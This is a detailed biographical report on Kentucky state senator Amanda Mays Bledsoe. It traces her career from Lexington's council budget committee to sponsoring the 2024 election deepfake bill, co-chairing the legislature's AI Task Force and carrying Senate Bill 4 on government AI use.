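# The career of Kentucky Senator Amanda Mays Bledsoe and the path to AI policy

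## Education, policy work and the Lexington council

Amanda Mays Bledsoe is a Republican state senator from Lexington, Kentucky, who sponsored Senate Bill 4, the state's 2025 law on the use of artificial intelligence in government and elections. She studied philosophy and diplomacy, and before joining the Senate she was best known in Lexington for her work on the city budget. Her career is an example of how a generalist comes to write a state's rules on AI.

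### How the legislature works

Kentucky's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 100 members and a Senate of 38, and Republicans hold 32 of the Senate seats. The legislature can pass bills only while in session. Sessions open in January, and the early weeks can be slow. Bledsoe's first session, in 2023, began with four days of business and then broke until February 7. Between sessions, during the interim, committees and task forces hear witnesses and study subjects.

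The Legislative Research Commission (LRC) administers the Kentucky legislature year-round. According to its *2026 Directory* (2026), the LRC consists of the 16 leaders of both parties in both chambers, and its staff organize hearings, carry out studies and help members prepare bills. This help matters because most legislators have other occupations. The senators in the directory include a radiologist, a retired Navy SEAL and the owner of a concrete company. Bledsoe's entry lists two degrees and her service on the city council, but no private occupation. The LRC can also set up task forces, including the one on AI that Bledsoe later co-chaired.

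### Two degrees and a job with the states

Bledsoe was born in Lexington and earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and classical studies from Hillsdale College, a private liberal arts college in Michigan. She studied there from 1996 to 2000, according to Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' records. In 2001 she earned a master's degree from the University of Kentucky's Patterson School of Diplomacy and International Commerce, a small graduate school of international affairs that teaches diplomacy, security, trade and development.

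Bledsoe's first listed job, according to Vote Smart, was at the Council of State Governments (CSG), where she was a senior policy analyst and senior program manager from 2001 to 2005. CSG Midwest's *About Us* describes CSG as a nonpartisan association of state officials that serves all three branches of government in every state and the US territories. CSG provides legislatures with research and a way to learn from one another, but has no power to make law.

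Some of that work is reference publishing, such as the *Book of the States*, a compendium of tables and charts on state government. CSG also helps states write interstate compacts, which are formal agreements on problems that cross state borders. More than 200 are now in effect, according to CSG West (2026). Each year, a committee with members from all 50 states selects laws that one state has tried and others might want, and CSG publishes them online in a volume for state leaders and their staff. These are the services of recent years, and the mix in 2001 may have been different.

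Kentucky is linked to CSG through the LRC, which carries out the association's program in the state, according to the directory. So nearly two decades before Bledsoe became a state legislator, she had worked on the staff of an institution that legislators use. It is harder to judge how far that experience shaped her later bills, because neither Vote Smart nor the biography that her caucus, Kentucky Senate Republicans (2024), issued with an award announcement names the subjects she handled at CSG. The caucus lists the job among her past roles, which agrees with Vote Smart's end date of 2005, so any voter guide that presents it as her current job is out of date.

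Bledsoe then taught as an adjunct, a part-time instructor hired by the course. Vote Smart lists her as adjunct faculty at Midway College from 2008 to 2011 and as an adjunct instructor in the Kentucky Community and Technical College System in 2011. According to the caucus biography, these posts focused on homeland security and emergency management, which cover how governments prepare for and respond to attacks and disasters. These subjects are closer to the practical work of government than either of her degrees, but the biographies don't list her courses, so it is unclear whether she taught anything about computer security or data.

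Bledsoe gave a brief, general explanation for entering public life. "I've always had a passion for public service and I love helping people," she told KET, Kentucky's public television network, in *Sen. Amanda Mays Bledsoe (R) District 12* (2023). She described the Senate as an extension of her service at city hall. She did not mention CSG, the classroom or any single issue that had drawn her in.

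### Winning the 10th district

Lexington and Fayette County share a merged government, whose legislature is the Urban County Council. Twelve members represent districts and three represent the whole county. District members serve two-year terms, up to six in a row, and the council sets policy, adopts budgets and levies taxes within the limits of state law and the local charter, according to the City of Lexington's *Office of the Urban County Council*. Council elections are nonpartisan, so Bledsoe's party did not appear beside her name on the ballot.

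In 2014 she ran for the 10th district seat against Harry Clarke, who had held it for one term. She won on November 4 by 4,571 votes to 4,178, according to Ballotpedia's *Lexington, Kentucky municipal elections, 2014*. *2014 LFUCG City Council Election Results*, a notice from the local land-use group Fayette Alliance, also lists her as the winner. Clarke was one of only two district incumbents to lose to a challenger that day.

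The new council had its first official working day the following January, as WUKY's *Kay Optimistic About New Council* (2015) reported, so biographies differ on when her service began. The LRC's directory gives 2014, the year of the election, and Vote Smart gives 2015, the year she took office. Both end her service in 2022, which makes four two-year terms. Ballotpedia's *Municipal elections in Fayette County, Kentucky (2019)* lists no challenger in the 10th district in 2018.

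An early vote placed Bledsoe among the council's fiscal conservatives. In November 2015 the council took up an ordinance to raise the local minimum wage to $10.10 an hour over three years. Supporters, led by Vice Mayor Steve Kay, said that 20,000 to 30,000 people would benefit directly. Kevin Stinnett, an at-large member, estimated that it would cost local businesses $92 million and predicted lost jobs and shorter hours. The ordinance passed 9–6, with Bledsoe voting against it. *Lex. Minimum Wage Ordinance Approved in 9-6 Vote* (Cavanaugh, 2015) includes the roll call but not her reasons.

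### The budget committee

By January 2019 Bledsoe chaired the Budget, Finance and Economic Development Committee, according to Kay's (2019) blog post *Lexington's New Administration and Council Take Shape*. She was still chair in mid-2022. Committees choose their chairs every two years (City of Lexington, *Overview of council committees*), so her colleagues must have picked her at least twice.

The budget committee is the most important of the council's four standing committees. All three at-large members sit on it, as do the chairs of the other three committees. The City of Lexington's *Budget, Finance and Economic Development Committee* (2024) sets out its yearly cycle. In January members review the annual financial report and a forecast of the occupational tax, the city's tax on wages. In October they discuss the fund balance, the money the city holds in reserve, and late in the year they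 review the council's own budget. The committee also handles regular financial updates, the outside audit, capital projects and economic development. WEKU's *Lexington Council Facing Decisions On Budget* (2019) describes a typical item from the first year in which Bledsoe is documented as chair. That October, the mayor's chief of staff brought the committee the administration's recommendations for a decision on just over $2 million in unassigned revenue.

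The chair leads financial oversight throughout the year, but the full 15-member council makes the main budget decisions. Under the city code, when the mayor's proposed budget arrives each spring, the committee becomes a committee of the whole council, and the vice mayor or someone the vice mayor picks presides.

In April 2020, during the pandemic, Mayor Linda Gorton proposed a $372 million budget and compared it to a wartime budget. She expected a $40 million revenue shortfall and planned to cover it with savings, a hiring freeze and more than $12.6 million in cuts. About $6 million of the cuts were to social services and outside agencies. WUKY's *Lexington Mayor* (2020) quoted council member Angela Evans, who feared that they would wipe out many providers.

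The council then reversed part of this after learning that about $5 million in federal relief was on its way. Members restored millions of dollars for partner agencies and affordable housing, and used the federal money to refill the city's rainy day fund. They also voted for a $2.5 million package to help small businesses, with half set aside for firms owned by women or minorities. Bledsoe, as chair, warned the nonprofit groups whose funding had been restored. "You've got a year and we're going to help you through funding," she said in WEKU's *Lexington City Council Restores Some Funding In Budget*, but it would be "tough to continue like this." She was on the advisory boards of two charities at the time, the Salvation Army and Natalie's Sisters, according to Vote Smart.

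The squeeze Bledsoe predicted did not arrive when she expected. Gorton praised the funding for nonprofit agencies and social services in the next year's $400 million general fund budget, and the city expected well over $100 million more in federal pandemic aid, according to WEKU's *Lexington City Council Gives Final Approval To New Budget* (2021). Bledsoe's caution was reasonable given the forecasts of spring 2020, before federal aid changed the city's budget outlook.

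By 2022 the argument had shifted to whether the city was spending too freely. Gorton proposed a $460 million budget, and the council raised it to $473 million. The additions included $5 million to retain police and other public safety staff and $2.5 million to study one road corridor. In WEKU's *Lexington city council completes its budget review and modifications* (2022), Bledsoe defended the result as "trying to drive down violence in our community."

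Two members voted against the budget. *Some on Council say budget headed for iceberg*, published by lexingtonky.news, a local site that mixes reporting with opinion, presented their case. The city projected revenue of $419 million, well below its planned spending, even after assuming growth of 4.9 percent. David Kloiber, who was running for mayor, objected that the city was using one-time money for projects with recurring costs, and foresaw layoffs and tax increases. Kay conceded that the budget had "a lot of one-time money in it" but called it sound and balanced.

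These reports show Bledsoe speaking for the council's budgets in a lean year and a rich one. They do not show which changes were her idea, and she should not be credited with the totals, since 15 members amended the mayor's plan together. She made a more modest and plausible claim to KET, that she brought to the Senate a knowledge of how to appropriate money and "look at unintended consequences." WEKU's *Making the legislative transition from Lexington city government to state government* (2023) reported that she also believed her city budget work helped her win a Senate budget post in her first weeks there.

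### Technology before the Senate

No available record shows Bledsoe working on technology policy in these years, either at CSG or on the council. In December 2017, while she was a member, the council approved a ten-year franchise that let MetroNet start building a high-speed fiber network in the county (WEKU, *Lexington Council Approves New Cable Franchise*, 2017), but nothing indicates that the franchise was her project.

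A council vote on police cameras was closer to her later work on AI policy. In March 2022, Lexington began a one-year trial of 25 license plate readers from the company Flock. The cameras scan the plates of passing cars and check them against plates that police have linked to crimes. When a plate matches, the system alerts officers to where the car was. The council included money for 75 more cameras in that year's budget in case it chose to keep the program.

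The decision came before the trial ended. In late November, with months left, Gorton and the police chief asked the council to buy the cameras by the end of the year. Members argued for an hour over whether they had enough data and whether deciding so soon went back on the original plan for the trial. Some residents feared for their privacy and expected police to use the cameras most heavily against communities of color, while supporters pointed to crimes the cameras had helped solve. Bryant (2022) describes both positions in *Council Votes to Expand the Flock Camera Program*, an account for the civic education group CivicLex.

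On December 6, at its last meeting of the year, the council approved the expansion. Four members voted no and one was absent. Everyone else voted yes, according to lexingtonky.news' *Lame duck Council votes to advance Flock license plate reader expansion* (2022), so Bledsoe must have voted yes, although neither account names or quotes her. The vote let a public agency use an automated system to single people out, and Senate Bill 4 would later deal with a related problem on a larger scale, but there is no sign that she saw the vote that way at the time. A yes vote on a police purchase, weeks before she left for the Senate, is weak evidence of an interest in technology.

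The following February, Bledsoe named different concerns when KET asked about her plans as a new senator: tax reform, how state and local governments fund their work, education, health care and policing. She said she had arrived without "a long list of passionate issues" and meant to spend much of the first session listening.

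## Election to the Senate and the posts held there

Bledsoe left the council at the end of 2022 to represent the Senate's 12th district, which covers Boyle, Mercer and Woodford counties and part of Fayette. About 121,000 people live there. She won the seat less than a year after the legislature redrew the district, and her first term began on January 1, 2023. Senators serve four-year terms and have no term limits.

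### A redrawn district

Alice Forgy Kerr, a Lexington Republican, had held the seat since 1999 and did not run again in 2022. Her district lay inside Fayette County, and she won some of her elections there narrowly. Ballotpedia's *Kentucky State Senate District 12* lists her share of the vote in 2010 as 51.2 percent. In 2018 she took 50.7 percent, beating the Democrat Paula Setser-Kissick by 26,874 votes to 26,102.

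Kentucky's legislature draws its own districts, and the governor can veto the maps. The state constitution requires districts to be contiguous and to keep counties whole where possible. On January 6, 2022, the Senate passed a new map of its 38 districts by 28–4, and the House approved it two days later by 67–23. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, let the Senate map become law without his signature on January 21. He vetoed the separate House map, but the legislature overrode him. During the debates, Democrats complained, mainly about the House districts, that Republicans had split urban areas to their own advantage.

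Fayette County now contains parts of seven Senate districts. Six of the seven senators are Republicans, and Bledsoe is the only one of those six based in Fayette, according to the Legislative Research Commission. Her district combines part of Lexington with three neighboring counties.

Results in the governor's races suggest that the new lines moved the 12th district toward Republicans by roughly 11 points. Beshear carried the old district by about 22 points in 2019 and the new one by 15 in 2023, even though his statewide margin grew from under half a point to about five. Voters in the new district still back candidates from both parties. Donald Trump won it by almost 18 points in 2024, a year after Beshear's victory there, and in January 2025 registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats by only 46 percent to 43.

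### The 2022 election

Bledsoe became the Republican nominee without a primary because she was the only candidate left. One other Republican, Ross Mann, had entered the race, but Ballotpedia lists him as "withdrawn or disqualified."

Setser-Kissick had filed early to run a second time, but redistricting put her outside the district. Forward Kentucky reported in *Setser-Kissick withdraws; KDP to field new candidate* that she withdrew so that the Democrats could name someone else by September 1. By then Bledsoe had no opponent and had raised more than $100,000 for the race. Forward Kentucky favors Democrats, but its account of the vacancy fits Ballotpedia's list of candidates.

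In November Bledsoe beat the Democratic nominee, Bill O'Brien, by 29,181 votes to 19,046, or 60.5 percent to 39.5. Her margin of 21 points was far wider than Kerr's 1.5 points in 2018, but they ran in different districts. By the estimate above, redistricting could explain more than half of the difference. National conditions were also better for Republicans in 2022, and O'Brien entered late, so the result is poor evidence that Bledsoe was a stronger candidate than Kerr.

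### Committee posts

Within days of taking office, Bledsoe became vice chair of the Appropriations and Revenue Committee, which handles the state budget and taxes. She believed her council budget work helped her win the post. This is plausible, since few new legislators have spent years reviewing a public budget, but WEKU quoted none of the leaders who made the decision.

She noticed other differences from city hall. She now represented four counties, and she had to work out policy within a caucus in what she called "obviously a partisan environment." A retreat before the session, where each senator described their priorities, had helped her prepare.

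Kentucky's legislature writes a two-year budget in its even-year sessions. The House acts first, and the Senate committee then reviews that version and proposes changes. The chair, Christian McDaniel, runs the meetings and has the most say over which bills get a hearing. As vice chair, Bledsoe presides when he is away. The post gives her early and detailed knowledge of what state agencies spend, but not control of the budget.

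Three later directories show her still holding it. The Legislative Research Commission's *2024 Directory* (2024) also lists her as chair of the Enrollment Committee. As the last clerical step before a bill goes to the governor, the committee confirms that the final copy matches the text both chambers passed. The job requires care but involves little policy, and it seems to go to junior members. In 2025 it passed to Matt Nunn, who had just joined the Senate.

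At the same time, Bledsoe became vice chair of a second committee, Families and Children, according to the Legislative Research Commission's *2025 Directory* (2025). Its chair was Danny Carroll, who runs a disability charity in western Kentucky. The committee considers bills on matters such as child welfare and child care. Bledsoe succeeded Julie Raque Adams as vice chair and still held the post in 2026.

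These titles are common among Republican senators. In 2026, 29 of the 32 held a caucus leadership office or chaired or vice-chaired at least one committee. Bledsoe was the only senator with two vice chair posts. One was on the budget committee, which she had joined as vice chair in her first month. Greg Elkins and Shelley Funke Frommeyer, Republicans who entered the Senate in the same year as Bledsoe, had no such post in 2024 and became vice chairs in 2025. However, Bledsoe has not chaired a standing committee that deals with policy.

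None of her standing committees specializes in technology. The House has a committee on small business and information technology, but the Senate has no equivalent. So when the legislature began considering AI, no Senate chair had an obvious claim to the subject, which may have made it easier for Bledsoe, a budget specialist, to take it on.

Bledsoe has also served on two bodies outside the standing committees. One is the Commission on Race and Access to Opportunity, which she has co-chaired. The legislature created it in 2021 to study disparities in areas such as education, health and criminal justice. The co-chairs share the work of setting the agenda and running the hearings, and the commission can only recommend changes.

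The other, the Tobacco Settlement Agreement Fund Oversight Committee, monitors how Kentucky spends its share of the 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies, much of which supports farming. Sources disagree on whether Bledsoe has been its co-chair or an ordinary member. The LRC's directories list only the officers of standing committees, so they do not resolve this or date either appointment.

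### Legislation outside AI

Bledsoe's other bills include Senate Bill 58, which would require a license for professions that assess hearing and speech, according to the voter guide Branch (2026). Licensing is a routine subject for a state legislature and has no direct connection to her budget work. Branch deserves some caution, since its account of her employment is out of date.

The same guide found that her campaign website had no information on the economy or public safety in March 2026. That is a limited public platform for someone who had been vice chair of the budget committee for three years. It is consistent with what she said when she arrived in the Senate, that she had no long list of causes.

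### The decision not to run for Congress

In 2025 Bledsoe was mentioned as a possible successor to Andy Barr, the Republican who represented Kentucky's 6th Congressional District, which includes Lexington. Barr was running for the US Senate.

Bledsoe declined to run for Congress in July. WUKY's *State Sen. Amanda Mays Bledsoe won't be seeking a congressional seat* reported that she gave family and health reasons and said a campaign would take more time than she had. Her decision applied only to that election cycle. She also signaled support for a candidate who had not yet entered the race.

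Ralph Alvarado, a former state senator who was then Tennessee's health commissioner, soon announced that he was considering the race. Forward Kentucky's *Republican physician politician says he might return to Kentucky* linked the timing to Bledsoe's withdrawal from consideration. Alvarado later won the Republican nomination.

Bledsoe would probably have had to give up her place in the legislature to run, because her Senate seat was also up in November 2026 and Kentucky law generally prevents a candidate's name from appearing twice on the same ballot. Her decision not to run came four months after Senate Bill 4, which she sponsored, became law, and it kept her in the Senate while the state was starting to apply the law. Her stated reasons do not suggest that AI policy was a factor.

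### Re-election without an opponent

Bledsoe filed for a second term on November 6, 2025, according to the Kentucky Secretary of State. Ballotpedia listed O'Brien as a candidate in the Democratic primary, which suggested a rematch. A later Ballotpedia entry, *Tyler Dean*, showed O'Brien competing with a second Democrat.

The official record contradicts both entries. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Candidate Filings with the Office of the Secretary of State* lists only Bledsoe and Tyler K. Dean as primary candidates in the 12th district. O'Brien is not among the candidates who filed or withdrew, so he almost certainly never submitted papers. Branch's *Tyler K. Dean* also describes Dean as unopposed in the primary. Dean, who lives in Danville and works in the beverage industry, had never run for office before.

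Dean became the nominee but withdrew on August 11, 2026, twelve weeks before the election. The Kentucky Secretary of State gives no reason. No one took Dean's place on the ballot, though in 2022 the Democrats had replaced a candidate who withdrew.

Bledsoe won without opposition on November 3, 2026. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *2026 General Election* (2026) lists 31,531 votes for her and no write-ins against her in an unofficial count last updated four days later, with every county reporting. This was the highest total for any Senate candidate that day and 2,350 more than she had received in 2022. Because voters had no alternative on the ballot, the total is weak evidence of how many preferred her to a Democrat. Ten of the 19 Senate races had no Democrat on the ballot.

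A contested race might have been harder for Bledsoe than the one in 2022. *The 'blue wave' extends to Frankfort, as Kentucky Democrats make gains* (Sonka and Goodman, 2026) reports that Democrats defeated nine Republican incumbents in suburban legislative districts. Two were senators, Raque Adams and Lindsey Tichenor. Alvarado also lost the congressional race Bledsoe had passed up, by 138,777 votes to 114,030, to the Democrat Zach Dembo. Dean's withdrawal spared Bledsoe a campaign in a bad year for Republicans around Lexington, though she might still have won, since her district includes rural areas and had favored her heavily four years earlier.

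### The caucus leadership

Republicans kept their supermajority and will have 30 Senate seats in January, down from 32. A week after the election, the caucus announced that its five leaders would keep their offices for 2027 and 2028, as no one had challenged them. Schmitt (2026), in *Kentucky Senate Majority Leaders Unopposed, Leadership Team to Remain Unchanged*, names them as follows:

- Robert Stivers, Senate president
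- David Givens, president pro tempore
- Max Wise, majority floor leader
- Mike Wilson, majority whip
- Robby Mills, majority caucus chair

Bledsoe has never held one of these leadership offices. Republican senators choose the five leaders, while the Committee on Committees, which Stivers chairs, hands out committee assignments. Stivers also chairs the Rules Committee, which helps decide when bills reach the floor. All five leaders sit on the LRC, so they have a say in which subjects get a task force. Bledsoe's vice chair posts and her later role as co-chair of the AI Task Force therefore depended on the leadership's confidence in her.

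Each of the five had chaired a policy committee before joining the leadership. Some of those chairs will soon be vacant. Raque Adams led Licensing and Occupations, and Jimmy Higdon, who led Transportation, did not run again. Tichenor's defeat also leaves the Education Committee without a vice chair.

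## The 2024 election deepfake bill and the first AI Task Force

Bledsoe's first known work on AI was Senate Bill 131, which she introduced on January 25, 2024, early in her second session. It would have let candidates sue over election messages that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) of them. The Senate passed the bill without opposition, but the House never voted on it. By June, Bledsoe was co-chair of the legislature's first task force on AI.

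Other Kentucky legislators looked at AI before Bledsoe did. On July 31, 2023, two consultants told a joint House and Senate committee how state agencies might use chatbots and similar tools, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Ky. lawmakers discuss artificial intelligence applications in state government*. Bledsoe has no known bill or public statement on AI from before 2024, and she did not include it among the concerns she listed to KET as a new senator.

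### How Senate Bill 131 would have worked

The bill created a right to sue but no criminal penalty. The version that left committee, the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to elections* (2024), applied to synthetic media in an "electioneering communication."

The bill defined synthetic media as an image, audio recording or video of an identifiable person, deliberately manipulated to create a realistic but false impression. It had to convince a reasonable person that a real individual had done or said something that never happened, and that individual must not have consented. It also had to give a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original, so brightening a photograph would not have qualified.

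The bill defined an electioneering communication as a message that clearly referred to a ballot measure or a candidate for state, county, city or district office, and reached people who could vote in that contest. The message could be sent through almost any medium, including broadcasts, the internet, billboards, mail and phone calls to homes. The bill covered only messages sent in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. It excluded news and commentary in independent outlets, and messages that membership organizations sent only to their members and their members' families.

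Only the candidate shown or heard in the fake could sue. The defendant was the sponsor, meaning whoever paid for the message, directly or through an intermediary. The candidate could seek damages and a court order to stop publication. The case went to the circuit court in the candidate's home county, where the candidate had to prove the use of synthetic media by "clear and convincing evidence," a stricter standard than in most civil suits. The sponsor had a defense if the message carried a clear disclosure that people were likely to notice, but the bill did not prescribe its wording.

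Outlets that carried a deepfake were mostly safe from lawsuits. A website or newspaper risked liability if it deliberately removed a disclosure and did nothing when notified, or if its own changes turned a message into synthetic media. In a newspaper column, *Legislative update*, Bledsoe wrote that candidates could also take action against the software's developers and owners (Mays-Bledsoe, 2024), but the committee's text contains no such provision.

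Suppose a candidate for the Kentucky House had discovered a fake audio clip of herself on October 15, 2024, three weeks before the general election. Her opponent's campaign was paying to run the clip online, and it imitated her voice promising to close the county hospital. The bill would have covered the ad because the 60-day period began on September 6. She could have sued the campaign and asked a judge to take the ad down before the election. The bill encouraged courts to move quickly but set no deadline, so a ruling might still have come too late.

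She might also have had trouble with the definition. If the campaign had generated the clip from scratch, there would have been no original recording to compare it with, and a court would have had to decide whether the bill applied.

She would have lost her case if the ad had clearly disclosed that the voice was artificial, because the bill made disclosure a defense. She would also have had no claim if the ad had run only in August, which was too early for the bill to apply. The same was true if an outside group had paid for the ad without coordinating with her opponent, because the bill exempted these independent expenditures.

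### The dispute over outside groups

The exemption was the main point of contention when the Senate State and Local Government Committee took up the bill on February 21. Bledsoe presented it with Reggie Thomas, a Lexington Democrat and co-sponsor. A month earlier, robocalls in New Hampshire had imitated President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the state's primary. Thomas said that Congress ought to deal with such fakes but had not, so states were acting, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Bipartisan bill trying to shield Kentucky elections from ‘deep fakes’ clears committee* (2024). The Kentucky bill would probably not have covered a fake of Biden, because its list of offices did not include the presidency.

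Bledsoe called the bill "a crucial first step" that legislators would probably have to revise as the technology changed. She hoped the risk of a lawsuit would make some people think twice. "Far easier to spread a lie sometimes than combat the truth," she said in WEKU's *Kentucky General Assembly discussing legislation regarding A-I generated political messaging*. She did not object to campaigns using AI as such. In KET's *A.I. Politics*, she said it would be acceptable for a candidate to use AI to make an ad indoors on a rainy day, as long as the content was true. She was concerned about voters making decisions based on a false picture of a candidate.

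Gex Williams, a Republican from Verona, cast the only vote against the bill when it passed committee 10–1. He questioned its definition of synthetic media and called it a "band-aid." He predicted that candidates would still face deepfakes because independent groups would make them.

Damon Thayer, then the Republican floor leader, replied that federal law governs independent groups and "we can't regulate them here." This overstates the limit on states. Federal law governs spending on federal races, but states can require outside groups to disclose what they spend on state races and to label their ads. The bill took its definition of independent expenditures from a Kentucky statute. Legislators may have had good reasons to leave these groups out, such as avoiding a free speech challenge, but the omission was at least partly a choice.

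Bledsoe largely conceded Williams's point. In *Kentucky bill takes narrow aim at deepfakes in political campaigns*, she told James that the bill "doesn't stop people from, on the side, doing their own thing." She said she had tailored it to match existing campaign law, and that Kentucky should join the states that had adopted at least some protection. This is a reasonable case for a partial measure, but it doesn't answer Williams's objection, because a campaign's allies could have run the ads that the campaign itself could not.

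### Passed by the Senate, stopped in the House

The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on February 23, two days after the committee vote, so Williams either changed his vote or did not cast one. Besides Bledsoe and Thomas, the sponsors were Gerald Neal, a Louisville Democrat, and Brandon Storm, a Republican from London, Kentucky.

Denise Harper Angel, a Louisville Democrat, had asked in committee about making the bill take effect immediately, and Bledsoe welcomed the idea. The Senate added Harper Angel's emergency clause on the floor, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 131* (2024). Most Kentucky laws take effect about three months after a session ends, which would have been too late for the May primary.

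The House received the bill on February 26 and sent it to its elections committee on March 7, the last action in the legislature's record. BillTrack50 (2024), a private tracking service, links the bill to a committee meeting on March 14, but the legislature's record shows no hearing or vote that day. The bill died when the session ended in April.

No House leader is on record explaining why. A general reluctance to legislate on AI was probably not the reason, since the House had unanimously passed a bill that winter against trafficking in AI-generated child pornography.

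That summer, Bledsoe attended a national meeting of state legislators in Louisville, where 80 percent of those who answered a live poll thought AI threatened elections in their states. According to Hoptown Chronicle's *State lawmakers eye promise, pitfalls of AI ahead of November elections*, she expected to bring the bill back in 2025 but acknowledged that legislators also had to protect innovation and free speech. "You don't want to go too fast," she said, "but you also don't want to be too behind." Senate Bill 4 later included a section on synthetic media in elections.

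### Josh Bray and the creation of the task force

The idea for a task force came from the House, where Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon, introduced a resolution on January 9, 2024, that would have directed the LRC to set one up. The House adopted it 93–0 on January 22. The resolution reached a Senate committee three days later, the day Bledsoe introduced her deepfake bill, and went no further, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Concurrent Resolution 38* (2024).

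The resolution never passed the Senate, though some accounts credit it with creating the task force. The LRC established the group itself, which it can do without a resolution. Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Lawmakers Establish 2024 Task Forces, Stivers Names Members* (2024) announced it on June 3 as one of several that the LRC had recently authorized.

The task force's assignment still closely followed the text of Bray's resolution, the Kentucky General Assembly's *HCR 38* (2024). The task force was to study how other states, Kentucky agencies, businesses and the federal government used AI, and to recommend improvements in state operations and protections for consumers. Neither document mentions elections.

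The resolution proposed four members from each chamber, including one from the minority party, with the House speaker and the Senate president each naming a co-chair. The LRC did not follow this exactly. Senate President Robert Stivers appointed four Republicans (Bledsoe, Storm, Williams and Steve Meredith), and Thomas also served. Three of these five senators had sponsored the deepfake bill, and a fourth had voted against it in committee. Bray was the House co-chair, and Pamela Stevenson, a Louisville Democrat, also participated.

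### Why Bledsoe was chosen

Stivers named Bledsoe as the Senate co-chair. She said she was "honored and excited," according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Senator Bledsoe appointed to Artificial Intelligence task force* (2024). In February 2025 she thanked Senate leadership for "placing their trust in me" to lead the chamber's side of the task force, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Senate Passes Bledsoe's Bill Establishing an AI Framework for State Government* (2025), a release that the caucus prepared with help from AI. Neither source gives a reason for her selection.

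The deepfake bill is the best available explanation for Bledsoe's appointment. Four months earlier, she had carried an AI bill through the Senate with sponsors from both parties and no votes against it. The lack of a Senate technology committee and her budget work may also have helped. She sat on the subcommittees that review spending across state government, and the task force was to study how those agencies used AI. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and nothing suggests that Stivers chose her for technical expertise.

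### What the task force heard

The task force met six times between July 9 and November 13, 2024. Its speakers came mostly from government and from companies that sell AI, including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, according to the agendas and slides in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. One exception, in October, was Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist known for arguing that people may be unable to control advanced AI.

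At the first meeting, Ryan Harkins of Microsoft said companies had adopted ethical principles, but laws were needed to hold everyone to basic safety standards. Doug Robinson, who led the national association of state technology chiefs, said states were using AI for tasks such as translating websites but worried about disinformation, bias and weak data protection. Bray asked whether AI could clear backlogs of unemployment claims like those during the pandemic, and whether it would increase fraud. Robinson thought it could help detect fraud but could also help attackers, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky lawmakers hear how other states are regulating, using artificial intelligence* (2024).

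Bledsoe also brought up elections, which were not part of the assignment. She said in LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmakers introduce newly minted Artificial Intelligence Task Force* that someone in a basement could make up an ad and run it "without a lot of accountability." Her own bill might not have covered that person, because it exempted independent spending and defined a sponsor as someone who paid for a message.

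In August the task force reviewed AI use in Kentucky's own agencies. Ruth Day, head of the Commonwealth Office of Technology, the state's IT agency, described "very limited use." Her office had 30 AI tools available, but each agency decided how to use them. One agency used generative AI to find where people got stuck on its self-service website. Bledsoe asked whether the state had "a good handle" on employees using the tools wisely. Day said it did, though her office was still learning about the tools, according to the Legislative Research Commission's *Task force receives update on state use of AI* (2024). Day's staff were drafting a statewide policy and hoped to finish by Thanksgiving. Thomas asked to see it before the task force settled its plans for the 2025 session.

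The September meeting covered health care. In October Michael Adams, Kentucky's Republican secretary of state, warned that AI could have a significant effect on elections and urged legislators to consider making it a crime to impersonate an election official. In August he had told a reporter that AI was not among his top 10 or 20 worries.

### The recommendations

On November 13 the task force adopted seven findings and 11 recommendations. Most of the findings were general, for example that AI was advancing and that government and business were using it. The last finding was that the lack of AI safety legislation was a concern.

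Three of the recommendations asked the legislature to consider new rules on AI:

- Standards for state government's own use of AI, covering which uses are ethical and worthwhile, who approves them, what agencies disclose, and how they manage outside vendors and protect residents' data.
- Legislation to protect elections by encouraging responsible use of AI.
- Required disclosures when people communicate with AI chatbots.

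The others were mainly requests for study, funding or action by someone else, as listed in Kentucky House Majority Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Task Force shares findings and recommendations for responsible implementation* (2024):

- The federal government should act immediately to regulate AI.
- LRC staff should write a definition of AI for use in Kentucky legislation.
- The community college system should study how AI training from employers could count toward degrees.
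- The attorney general should check whether health care rules adequately protect patients' privacy.
- The attorney general should also review the laws on the use of a person's likeness.
- The legislature should consider one-time funding for centers that support responsible AI research.
- Infrastructure providers should adopt long-term plans for governing AI and protecting their data.
- The legislature should keep supporting policies that ensure enough electricity to meet rising demand.

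The first group reflects the interests of both co-chairs. The standards for government drew on Bray's resolution, and the election proposal addressed the problem that Bledsoe's failed bill had targeted. Bray's main concern was that people should stay in charge of important decisions. He told McGary (2024), in *Kentucky legislature AI Task Force co-chair discusses artificial intelligence's evolving challenges*, that a human and not an AI system should decide whether someone is eligible for government benefits. He also said that defining AI was one of the task force's hardest tasks, because even spell check is a basic form of it.

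Stevenson doubted that disclosure would stop criminals. She said experts had told the task force that they often could not tell whether AI had made something. The only solution they offered was labeling, she said, "but the crooks don't" label their fakes. Senate Bill 131 had the same weakness, because it gave candidates a remedy only if they could identify who had paid for a message.

Bledsoe preferred to move slowly on personal likeness. She expected court cases to shape that area and thought it made sense to wait for them instead of "trying to legislate in the front end," according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Kentucky lawmakers wrap up their first examination of artificial intelligence*. She was ready to act sooner on government and elections, and in February 2025 she and Bray introduced matching bills on both subjects in the two chambers. Hers became Senate Bill 4.

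## Senate Bill 4 and the AI work that followed

Senate Bill 4 became law on March 24, 2025, 34 days after Bledsoe introduced it. It sets rules for state agencies that use AI and gives candidates a limited remedy against deepfakes. The House weakened both parts before passing the bill, but the state's IT agency later adopted a policy stricter than the law on the riskiest systems. Bledsoe co-chaired a second task force in 2025. Judging by their titles, none of the bills she led in 2026 dealt with AI.

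### From recommendations to law

Bledsoe's caucus credits the 2024 task force with the work that led to Senate Bill 4. In October 2024, a month before the task force finished, the Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee examined how the executive branch used AI and made similar proposals. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the committee recommended that the Commonwealth Office of Technology write AI policies, choose a method for assessing risk and take an annual inventory of agencies' systems. The committee's *Executive Branch Use of AI Systems* (2024) adds a request for a report on AI purchasing. Senate Bill 4 contains versions of the first three proposals, so the task force was probably not its only source.

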